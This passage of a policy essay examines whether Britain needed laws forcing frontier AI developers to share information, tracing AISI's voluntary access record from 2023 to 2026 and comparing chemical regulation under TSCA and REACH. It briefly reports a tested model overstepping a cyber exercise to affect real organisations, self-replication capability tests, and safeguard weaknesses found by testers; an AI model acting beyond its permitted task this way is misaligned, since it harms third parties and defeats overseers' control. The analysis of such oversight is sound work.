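The paper proposed three immediate steps, none of which required a new law. The government would report failures in its own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly cut off someone's benefits. It would ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. It would also build the capacity to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. All three steps were forms of study, so a minister who sincerely wanted to study AI before legislating had no obvious reason to refuse them.

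But voluntary steps would have missed some of the incidents that matter most for frontier AI. One of Shaffer Shane's examples is a person who misuses an AI system to develop a biological weapon. If the developer notices and closes the account, no newspaper or hospital will hear about it, and the government will find out only if the developer chooses to report it or is legally required to. In September 2025 the think tank published a report on Britain's readiness for AI-related security incidents. According to Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it warned that the risk of major incidents was still growing.

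### Labour's promise and the case for a narrow law

Labour had promised in opposition to make companies report before they trained very capable models. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman before the 2024 election and technology secretary after it, also said that Labour would replace voluntary codes with law and "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. He did not say in that passage who would receive the data or what they would do with it. Elsewhere in the article he warns that losing control of advanced AI systems would be catastrophic, so he presumably wanted the law to do more than inform the government.

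Labour won the election in July 2024 and included the idea in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, later described this as a commitment to binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of parliamentary debates. Press reports in the summer of 2024 suggested that the bill would make companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

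Those reports appear in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), which makes the fullest British case for legislating in order to learn. The institute, the former prime minister's think tank, wrote it with academics and consulted people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, among others, who did not necessarily agree with all of it.

The institute accepted most of what Sunak had said about ignorance. In its view, nobody knew what future models would be able to do or how best to test them, and current models posed only limited risks to national security, so restrictive rules were not yet justified. But it thought Parliament could still pass a narrow law to improve the government's understanding and its capacity to regulate. The law would require well-funded developers to manage risks and report on their models, and would also cover monitoring and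 incident reporting after release. Small developers would be exempt at first.

The paper also offers a practical answer to Sunak's question about how to write laws for something not yet understood. Parliament would set the aims, and expert bodies would set and could revise the technical details, including which models to cover, what access testers should have and how companies should format their reports.

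The Tony Blair Institute was more cautious about model access than the Ada Lovelace Institute. It agreed that some tests need more than the ability to send prompts, but wanted a clear justification for each extra degree of access, because testers might leak trade secrets and other countries might copy an intrusive British demand. It also doubted that Britain had much bargaining power, since most development happens elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought Britain could make access a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people. Neither institute offered much evidence of how companies would respond.

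The two also disagreed about AISI. The Tony Blair Institute wanted a law to establish it as an independent technical body that would never become a regulator, because companies would trust a regulator less. AISI would report publicly on whether companies were complying, and someone else would enforce the rules. Until a suitable regulator existed, ministers could impose penalties using AISI's evidence.

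This division of labour probably would not protect trust as intended. A company deciding how much to show AISI will want to know where the evidence might end up, and will take little reassurance from the fact that a minister would impose the fine. A safe harbour for information that companies volunteer for research would help more.

The paper seems inconsistent in places. It recommends binding obligations on frontier developers, but it also cites the absence of similar American rules as a reason for "not regulating AI models at this stage" and concentrating on how people use them. Labour ministers eventually took the second position.

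### How the promise lapsed

The Tony Blair Institute had suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, but the government did not introduce one. According to *Fake bridge, real consequences*, a commentary by the communications firm SEC Newgate, ministers had put it off in favour of a "comprehensive" bill that might not arrive until mid-2026. This was a setback for anyone who wanted information-forcing rules early. A short law on reporting and access could have gone ahead by itself, but as part of a comprehensive bill it would have to wait until ministers had settled much harder questions.

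In July 2025 an MP asked the technology secretary in writing whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. Parallel Parliament's web page *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the exchange. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied without mentioning AISI. She wrote that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use".

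Under the point-of-use approach, a financial regulator deals with a bank's lending software and a medical regulator with a hospital's diagnostic tool. This is sensible for many harms, because a medical regulator knows far more than AISI about how a faulty diagnosis hurts a patient. But it has no reason to check whether the tool's underlying model could also help someone attack a power station, and it cannot test unreleased models. By saying "most", Clark left room for separate treatment of frontier models, but she did not say whether the government intended any.

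Campaigners had not yet given up on the bill. In August the Ada Lovelace Institute set out five tests for it, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). One was about how the government could learn whether a system was safe to deploy. Others were about control, including who would define "safe" and what powers regulators would have to intervene.

In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, said she could not speculate about legislation. She defended the voluntary arrangements, saying that close collaboration with AI companies had allowed AISI to test more than 30 models and that "we think this is the best way to proceed" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

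The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill, but it announced a "regulating for growth" bill that would create sandboxes, which are controlled settings where businesses can try out new products. Like a penalty default, sandboxes produce some information, because a company that wants to use one has to show the regulator how its product performs. But a developer with something to hide will not apply. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, feared that successful trials would lead ministers to switch off existing laws permanently.

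### The Lords debate of 4 June 2026

On 4 June, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for an AI bill, asked the government for its view of the case for one. His speech, recorded in Hansard, called for a law covering every sector. It would put principles such as transparency and accountability into statute, make businesses appoint "AI responsible officers" and require labels that would help artists and writers protect their work. His main reason was control, and he said that young people were losing their chance at jobs because software had rejected them without their knowledge.

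Holmes told ministers that "we know exactly what we need to do", and did not accept that the government knew too little to act. He also did not ask for model access or incident reports. He is therefore closer to Brent Mittelstadt, who rejected Sunak's claim of ignorance in 2023, than to people who make the information-forcing reply.

Lionel Tarassenko, the engineer who in 2023 had wanted driverless taxi companies to share their data, was by now a member of the Lords. He had proposed a private member's bill (one from outside the government) to make AISI an independent statutory body that would test advanced systems before and after release, but it failed to win a place in the ballot for debating time. He worried that a future government that shared President Trump's views on AI could close AISI overnight, because it was only a unit inside the technology department.

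Tarassenko did not say in his speech whether companies would have to provide their models for testing. A law can give AISI the job of testing models without obliging any company to provide them. Other peers did ask for compulsion. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, speaking from the government's own side, asked ministers to require testing before a model's public release. Lord Taylor of Warwick wanted Britain to copy a new American scheme for vetting powerful models but make it mandatory.

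Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, thought the voluntary approach was already working. Anthropic had recently let AISI examine Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which he took as proof that companies have a commercial incentive to prioritise safety. Watson drew nearly the opposite lesson. He said Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public, but a company more interested in profit might not be so careful. The Mythos case shows that a government can get access to a very dangerous model without compelling the company to provide it. But Anthropic's willingness is poor evidence of what its competitors would do, and a law compelling access would matter mostly for companies less willing than Anthropic.

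Lloyd replied for the government. She praised AISI, promised it the funding it needed and repeated that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Lord Harper, a Conservative, complained that he had not heard why the government had abandoned the approach it originally set out. Lloyd answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors. She added that data protection law and the Online Safety Act already covered some uses of AI.

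All of that was already true in July 2024, when Labour promised to legislate. She explained why a government might regulate AI at the point of use, but not why this one had changed its mind. She also left out the developers of frontier models, whom Labour had promised to regulate.

### July 2026 and a new prime minister

On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute published its most detailed demand yet. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises it as a call for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. The institute thought highly of AISI's technical work but objected that AISI relied on companies' cooperation and had no connection to anyone who could act on its findings. Learning about frontier AI had become the smaller part of the institute's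 case since 2023.

Three days later a peer told ministers in the Lords that AISI had no power to compel companies to engage with it or to protect the public from serious risks, and asked when regulation would come. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister replying that the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred rules suited to each context. Another peer pointed out that Australia was adopting mandatory standards for AI and got much the same answer. At the end of the session the minister said the government would always look for gaps in the law and act if necessary, but she did not say whether AISI's lack of powers was such a gap.

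A peer got further with a question about copyright, asking why the government had not committed itself to a legal duty of transparency when it had already accepted that more openness about training data would help authors and artists assert their rights. The minister said that the government's earlier copyright proposals had won over neither the creative industries nor the technology companies, and that it would continue work on the subject over the summer. The government knew what information it wanted companies to disclose and why, but was held up by conflicting interests, which more research into AI would not reconcile.

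Another peer asked whether the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, supported leaving AI to existing regulators. The minister talked about the cyber security bill then before Parliament but did not answer the question. Burnham later abolished the technology department, which had been responsible for Labour's promised AI bill. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that parts of the department had yet to be placed elsewhere in government. Tarassenko's warning about a unit inside a department began to seem less hypothetical, although reorganising a department is very different from closing AISI.

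### From "too early" to "the wrong place"

The Conservatives Sunak and Camrose had said that it was too early to legislate for frontier AI because the government needed to learn more first. Labour's Clark and Lloyd said that most regulation belonged with the bodies that oversee how people use AI. Evidence could in principle have changed the Conservative position, because once AISI had learned enough, the government would have had to legislate or explain why the findings made a law unnecessary. Lloyd's position created no such obligation. She told peers in June 2026 that AISI had been analysing AI systems for two and a half years, but did not claim that its findings counted against a law. Labour continued to wait without saying what AISI's work implied for legislation.

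Ministers could avoid the claim that government needs compulsory powers just to learn about frontier AI, partly because advocates rarely made that claim on its own. The peer who raised AISI's lack of powers in July 2026 asked about protecting the public in the same sentence, and the minister answered the part about protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute combined access with the power to block releases, and Holmes was making a different argument. The Tony Blair Institute and Shaffer Shane came closest to arguing for compulsion solely as a way to learn, but the Tony Blair Institute warned the government not to rush, and Shaffer Shane began with measures that needed no law.

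Even so, two ministers partly addressed the claim. Camrose treated cooperation as something the government could observe, and said a refusal would count in favour of a law, but he did not explain how anyone would detect a partial refusal. In January 2026 Lloyd offered AISI's tests of more than 30 models as evidence that collaboration worked. This supports premise 3, because a government that has examined that many models has learned something without compelling anyone.

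The 30 models show that voluntary access exists, but she did not say how many others AISI had asked to see, how deeply it could examine the ones it got, or what the developers already knew about them. A company could let AISI test every model it sells and still withhold its most worrying internal results.

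## What the AI Security Institute learned through voluntary access

AISI has worked without legal powers since it opened, so its record is the best evidence available on premise 3 of the study-first argument. If a well-funded institute could learn what the government needed from the models that companies chose to share, the case for compulsion would be much weaker.

### What the companies promised

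The promise of access began as a private deal in 2023, when, according to Time, Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of leading AI companies to let a government taskforce test their latest models before release. He announced it at London Tech Week that June and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having promised AISI pre-release access before the Bletchley summit. Press coverage of the summit added Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI and Inflection AI to the companies that had agreed to deepen Britain's access.

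The government never published the detailed terms, so outsiders could not tell what each company had promised, or by when. This mattered in April 2024, when Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI to test models before their public release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without this testing, and OpenAI and Meta were about to launch models that AISI had not seen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

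Politico may have missed some tests, because neither a company nor AISI would normally discuss an unannounced model. This complicates Viscount Camrose's idea that a refusal would count as evidence for a law, since outsiders could not tell a refusal from a secret test.

*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the notice announcing the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's May 2024 report, described refusals of access as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. The committee, which asked the next government to name the developers that refused, treated the agreement as a firm promise. But the Bletchley statement had described only a "shared ambition", so it is hard to show that a refusal breached it.

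The companies' next promises were more detailed but committed them to little on access. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models. Where details were too sensitive to publish, the companies would share them with trusted bodies, including their home governments, as appropriate. Most signatories had a home government other than Britain's, and the commitments did not oblige any of them to give AISI access to a model.

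### From 16 models to more than 30

Access still improved. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Officials said AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. In April 2026, according to Hansard, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told an MP that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings led to "tangible changes" before release, but he did not give an example.

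The total is a poor measure of cooperation. It had stood at "more than 30" since December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public overview of its results. AISI also tests models after release, and it tests open models, which anyone can download, so some of the 30 may have needed no cooperation from the developer. Narayan, like Baroness Lloyd in January, did not say how many models AISI had asked for. The total would strongly support premise 3 if AISI had asked for 32 models, but not if it had asked for 60.

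The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) access to models varied. In 2024 it could usually only send prompts and study the answers. By September 2025, OpenAI said it had given AISI versions of its models that would answer requests they normally refuse, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. Anthropic switched off its cyber safeguards when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. AISI also says that working closely with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their models.

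Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul promises set a minimum testing period, and AISI and its American partner called their 2024 results preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

Publication was even more restricted. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies. The Trends Report pools the results rather than comparing developers, so readers learn that some models have much weaker safeguards than others, but not which companies made them. AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse, which seems sensible. Withholding company names is harder to justify on those grounds, and is probably one of the concessions AISI makes to get access.

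### What AISI found

In his 2023 speech Sunak had warned about cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control. Two years later AISI could put numbers on all three.

Early in 2024, the models that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. By the time of the Trends Report the figure was 50%, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could finish a task normally requiring more than ten years' experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

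In biology, AISI compared non-experts who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure involving viruses (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from chances, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, just over half of the model group would have. Carrying out such a plan also takes much more than writing one.

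AISI ran simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Models' success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to copy itself.

AISI also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, though some companies were making progress. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier.

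The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, and newer models have made many of these figures out of date. But the government did not have these findings when Sunak spoke, and AISI obtained them without compelling anyone.

It is less clear how much of this depended on the companies' goodwill. Once a model is on sale, AISI can measure many of its abilities as a paying customer. It needs the developer's help to test a model before release or with its safeguards off. Testing without safeguards matters most for the dangers on Sunak's list, because a model that refuses to discuss a weapon may still be able to explain how to make one.

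The AI Security Institute (AISI) made some later findings without help from developers. It compared the hacking abilities of leading closed models with those of two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Chinese developers had not joined Britain's testing arrangements in 2023, but AISI can test any model they release for download. The result also shows why early access to closed models is valuable, since the government may have only about half a year to prepare between AISI first seeing a new hacking ability in a closed model and anyone being able to download a model with a similar ability.

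AISI made one of its most important discoveries by accident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report in August 2026 and has since changed its practice on internet access. Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour and published its analysis in October, on the same day as a separate report from AISI.

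A statutory inspector might have found the same thing, but the process would probably not have gone better. The developer supplied a version of its model with the cyber safeguards off, the tester reported a failure that embarrassed both, and each then published an analysis. This is close to the cooperative relationship ministers hoped for in 2023.

AISI has also improved the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. A disclosure law alone could not have produced such tools.

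### Goodwill with a law in the background

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". This is probably partly true, since a company that gives AISI a model gets free testing from more than 100 technical specialists, some with access to classified weapons knowledge that the company lacks.

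But for much of this period the companies also faced the prospect of a law. Labour promised one in July 2024, and that autumn MLex reported AISI's first 16 tests under a headline describing them as "ahead of statutory powers". Like Camrose's warning about refusals, that prospect gave the companies a reason to cooperate, so the improvement in access after the spring of 2024 is weak evidence of what they would do without it.

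The following two years are a slightly better test because Labour's promise to legislate faded. AISI still got access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 before their release in June 2026. The threat of a law was evidently not the only reason companies gave access, though ministers never ruled one out.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety testing. It published a short document about three weeks later and fuller information after that. Google said it was honouring its commitments and that AISI was among the outside testers that checked its models.

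The letter was mostly about what Google had told the public, so it does not show that Google withheld information from AISI. But Parliament would have to pass any law on frontier AI, and most of its members rely on what companies and ministers choose to publish. If AISI's findings stay with officials and companies, MPs gain little of the understanding that premise 1 requires.

### Models released with known weaknesses

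According to Hansard, a peer told the Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, and that Anthropic had released both models anyway. The peer asked the minister to accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" and to give AISI the power to delay or prevent a launch.

The minister did not dispute the account. She replied that AISI had tested both models in advance, and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. She repeated that each sector's regulators were best placed to judge the risks.

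This case is weak evidence for the information-forcing reply, though critics of voluntary testing often cite cases like it. AISI got the models in time and found the weaknesses. Even with the strongest access powers Parliament could have given it, AISI would have known much the same on launch day. The peer was asking for power over the release, and the case for that power rests on a failure to act on what was already known.

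A power over releases would also need a workable standard. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a rule against releasing any model with a known weakness would have blocked all of them.

The exchange is more damaging to the government's side in another respect, because studying first is harder to defend if the findings don't affect the decision about whether to legislate. Sunak had presented study as preparation for rules. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, ministers likewise promised that the evidence would inform policy decisions. But when a peer put a specific finding to the minister, she pointed to the advice the government had given and then restated a position about regulators that Labour had held for a year.

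### September 2026: Washington steps in

Access truly failed in the autumn. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company did not submit the model to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad.

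Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing. Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*) called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI, but that overlooks the reports about Claude 3 two years earlier. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra the same week, so this was at first one company's decision about one model. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

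On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as AISI's second blow that month. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not stopped AISI from testing Astra earlier that month.

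The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days.

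The next day, Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that Britain had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House, in Scotland, to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. AISI was now testing the latest generation of models. The only one he named was Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report.

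Narayan also wrote that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. Sunak had said the same in 2023. Three years later, a minister still had to negotiate with the companies, and now also with a foreign government, for the means to assess those risks independently.

This was a failure to learn, so it supports the information-forcing reply more directly than anything in the June debate. AISI could presumably test Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer once it was on sale, but it could not test Mythos 5.1 that way because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. For several weeks, Britain's main source of knowledge about new models depended on a decision in Washington.

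It is less clear that a British law would have prevented it. A penalty can persuade a developer that is protecting itself, but here another government wanted the developers to hold back. A legal duty in Britain might have given OpenAI and Anthropic a respectable reason to refuse Washington's request, which was not binding. But Washington also has binding tools. In June it had used export controls to cut off foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An American company facing both a US export ban and a British access order would almost certainly obey the ban. If the British law applied only to models on sale in Britain, the company could then comply with it by not selling the model there.

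A statutory power would therefore help most against a reluctant company and least against a determined foreign government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged part of this difficulty in November, noting that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. Some people also fear that a law would make companies less willing to share, and the events of September don't show whether it would.

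### METR's redacted evidence

AISI mostly tests finished or nearly finished models, but some of the most important facts about frontier AI arise earlier, inside the company, including how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, extensive non-public data on this question for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

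Readers could not check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's account, and said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

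Anthropic had published its own risk report in August, and METR saw a fuller version that included private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. An official with only the public report would have had much less evidence for judging whether they had.

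Companies do not always redact so heavily. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redactions had mattered to its conclusions. The later study addressed a different question and involved information much closer to trade secrets, which raised *c*, the cost of making the evidence public in the disclosure formula.

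This is the best case in AISI's first three years for a duty to disclose, even though AISI was not the evaluator. The developer already held important information that outsiders could not reproduce, and it had a strong commercial reason to keep that information from the public. That reason applies mainly to publication, because Anthropic was worried about other AI developers. A law requiring it to show the evidence to a few officials in confidence would meet most of its objection, provided they could keep it secret.

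The case has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, on terms that allowed METR to say publicly how much was missing. We don't know whether Anthropic would have shown AISI the same evidence on request, and the government cannot claim it was refused if it has not asked. Second, the evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what it meant. British officials with a legal right to see all of it would have had the same difficulty.

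## Compelled and volunteered information in chemicals and aviation

By late 2026 AISI had only three years' experience of voluntary access, and no legal powers to compare it with. Regulators of chemicals and aviation have used both legal duties and voluntary disclosure for about half a century. Their experience gives some idea of what information each can produce, and of how badly a legal duty works when its drafters get the conditions wrong.

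### A power that needed evidence first

In 1976 the US Congress declared that companies making chemicals should be responsible for developing data on their effects. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make them run tests. But EPA could do so only by writing a formal rule for the chemical, and it first had to find that:

- the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might have substantial exposure to it
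- existing data were insufficient to determine or predict its effects
- testing was necessary to produce the missing data

EPA could show fairly easily that data were missing, but it was harder to show a possible risk, because the best evidence would have come from the tests it wanted to require. Denison (2007) calls this a "classic Catch 22" in *High Hopes, Low Marks*. EPA could rely on exposure instead, but then it needed to know how many people came into contact with the chemical, how, and for how long, and it mostly had to estimate.

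About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. EPA had made companies test fewer than 200 of them, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA officials said that a single testing rule could take two to ten years.

TSCA built the study-first argument into an information-forcing law. EPA could legally require companies to produce evidence about a chemical, but only if it already had some, so tests were harder to order for chemicals that people knew less about.

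The same law treated new chemicals differently. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it started making one and hand over any test data it had. It did not have to run tests first, and only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. But if EPA lacked the information to judge a new chemical that might be risky or widely used, the agency could restrict production until it had enough. This worked like a penalty default because it gave the company a reason to supply the data.

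EPA issued orders of this kind for more than 1,200 new chemicals. Companies withdrew their notices for over 1,600 others, sometimes after EPA signalled that it would demand tests or impose limits. An EPA official told GAO that companies might doubt they would recoup the cost of testing. Some of the withdrawn chemicals may have been harmless and useful. If so, their withdrawal is the kind of loss described in premise 4 of the study-first argument.

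TSCA also skewed the information EPA received. Companies had to report results that suggested a substantial risk, but they generally did not have to report reassuring ones. EPA estimated the toxicity of most new chemicals with models based on similar substances, and its officials said data on harmless chemicals would have made the models more accurate. A law that made AI developers report only their alarming test results would leave a similar gap.

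### Volunteers and the files they already had

In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts over a million pounds a year. It checked for six basic kinds of information, such as short-term toxicity and effects on reproduction. It found all six for only 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%.

EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge instead of writing thousands of rules. It invited companies to "sponsor" chemicals by publishing summaries of existing studies and filling the gaps. Companies could either volunteer or face regulation, according to Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012) in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*. EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reports that by July 2004 companies had sponsored 2,222 chemicals and 330 had no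 sponsor.

Denison worked for Environmental Defense, a campaign group that had helped to launch the programme. He graded it in July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline for final data, and gave the industry a D and EPA a C minus. Companies had submitted final data sets for about 1,100 chemicals, 40% of the original list, and EPA had not yet checked the quality of the data. Even so, companies had volunteered basic data on several times as many chemicals in nine years as EPA had compelled them to test in thirty.

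This counts against the view that a government can learn only by compulsion. A government choosing between TSCA's test rules and the Challenge should have chosen the Challenge. The threat of regulation probably helped to recruit volunteers, but EPA mostly didn't carry it out. By 2007 it had required tests for only 16 of the 265 chemicals that still had no sponsor.

Volunteers could also decline tests that EPA recommended. After reviewing their plans, EPA recommended 154 additional tests, and Bishop and colleagues found that companies declined 79 of them. Denison thought the quality of the companies' first submissions had fallen considerably as the programme went on. Nearly 600 more chemicals had reached the million-pound threshold since the programme began, and companies had sponsored only 40% of those.

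The most useful result for the information-forcing reply is that 59% of the existing studies companies submitted, more than 6,800, had not been public before. Companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the data points. Much of the information that EPA found missing in 1998 was therefore already in company files, and a duty to hand over those files could have supplied it.

TSCA allowed EPA to demand copies of existing studies. Industry representatives told GAO that EPA could have used this power first and then decided which chemicals needed more tests. EPA officials objected that using it required a separate rule, which could take months or years.

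Some of the ignorance came from incomplete searching rather than secrecy. Bishop and colleagues, who worked for the animal rights group PETA, note that EPA overlooked many databases when it searched for data in 1998. They estimate that running the full set of tests on every chemical in their review would have used 3.5 million animals. Companies used about 127,000, because they could rely on old results and on data from similar chemicals. A regulator that demands new tests before asking for old results can cause a lot of unnecessary testing.

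### The 2016 reform

Since Congress amended TSCA in 2016, EPA has been able to order tests whenever it needs new information for a risk evaluation, without writing a rule or first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. But it must explain why it needs the information, describe how it used existing data and justify any tests on vertebrate animals. Outside risk evaluations and a few other listed purposes, EPA must still find possible risk or exposure before ordering tests, according to its *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*.

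The reform removed most of the Catch-22, but few tests followed. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* contains fifteen chemicals. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing for chemical companies, reports that by mid-2026 EPA had not issued a test order since October 2024. The firm did not expect more until EPA had received companies' existing studies on its next group of chemicals. Asking for existing studies first is sensible, but EPA had postponed the deadline for them to May 2027.

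Companies can also challenge an order in court. In March 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to feed quail 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in making other chemicals, to find out whether long-term exposure affects reproduction in birds. A trade association sued, and in July 2024 a federal appeals court set the order aside. Judge Henderson (2024), in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that EPA could not defend the order with evidence it had not made public when issuing it.

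This is a reasonable protection for companies, but it would be awkward for frontier AI, because the best reason to suspect that a model could help build a weapon may be a test result that officials do not want to publish. British courts would apply their own rules, but a British law would still need a way for developers to challenge orders whose grounds are secret.

EPA was short of capacity as well as evidence. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals since 2016, partly because of gaps in workforce planning. AISI, by contrast, has had plenty of experts but no powers.

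### Data before sale in Europe

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, generally requires companies to register a substance and file data on it before they make or import a tonne or more of it in a year. Without the data, they may not sell the substance. Officials do not have to suspect a danger to require the data.

REACH registration also demands less of officials than licensing does, because they do not have to decide that a substance is safe before it goes on sale and can examine the file later. A similar rule for frontier AI could bar developers from releasing a model until they had filed its test results, without requiring the government to approve the model.

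By the last deadline for registering existing chemicals, in May 2018, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*. TSCA's test rules and the Challenge had each covered far fewer substances.

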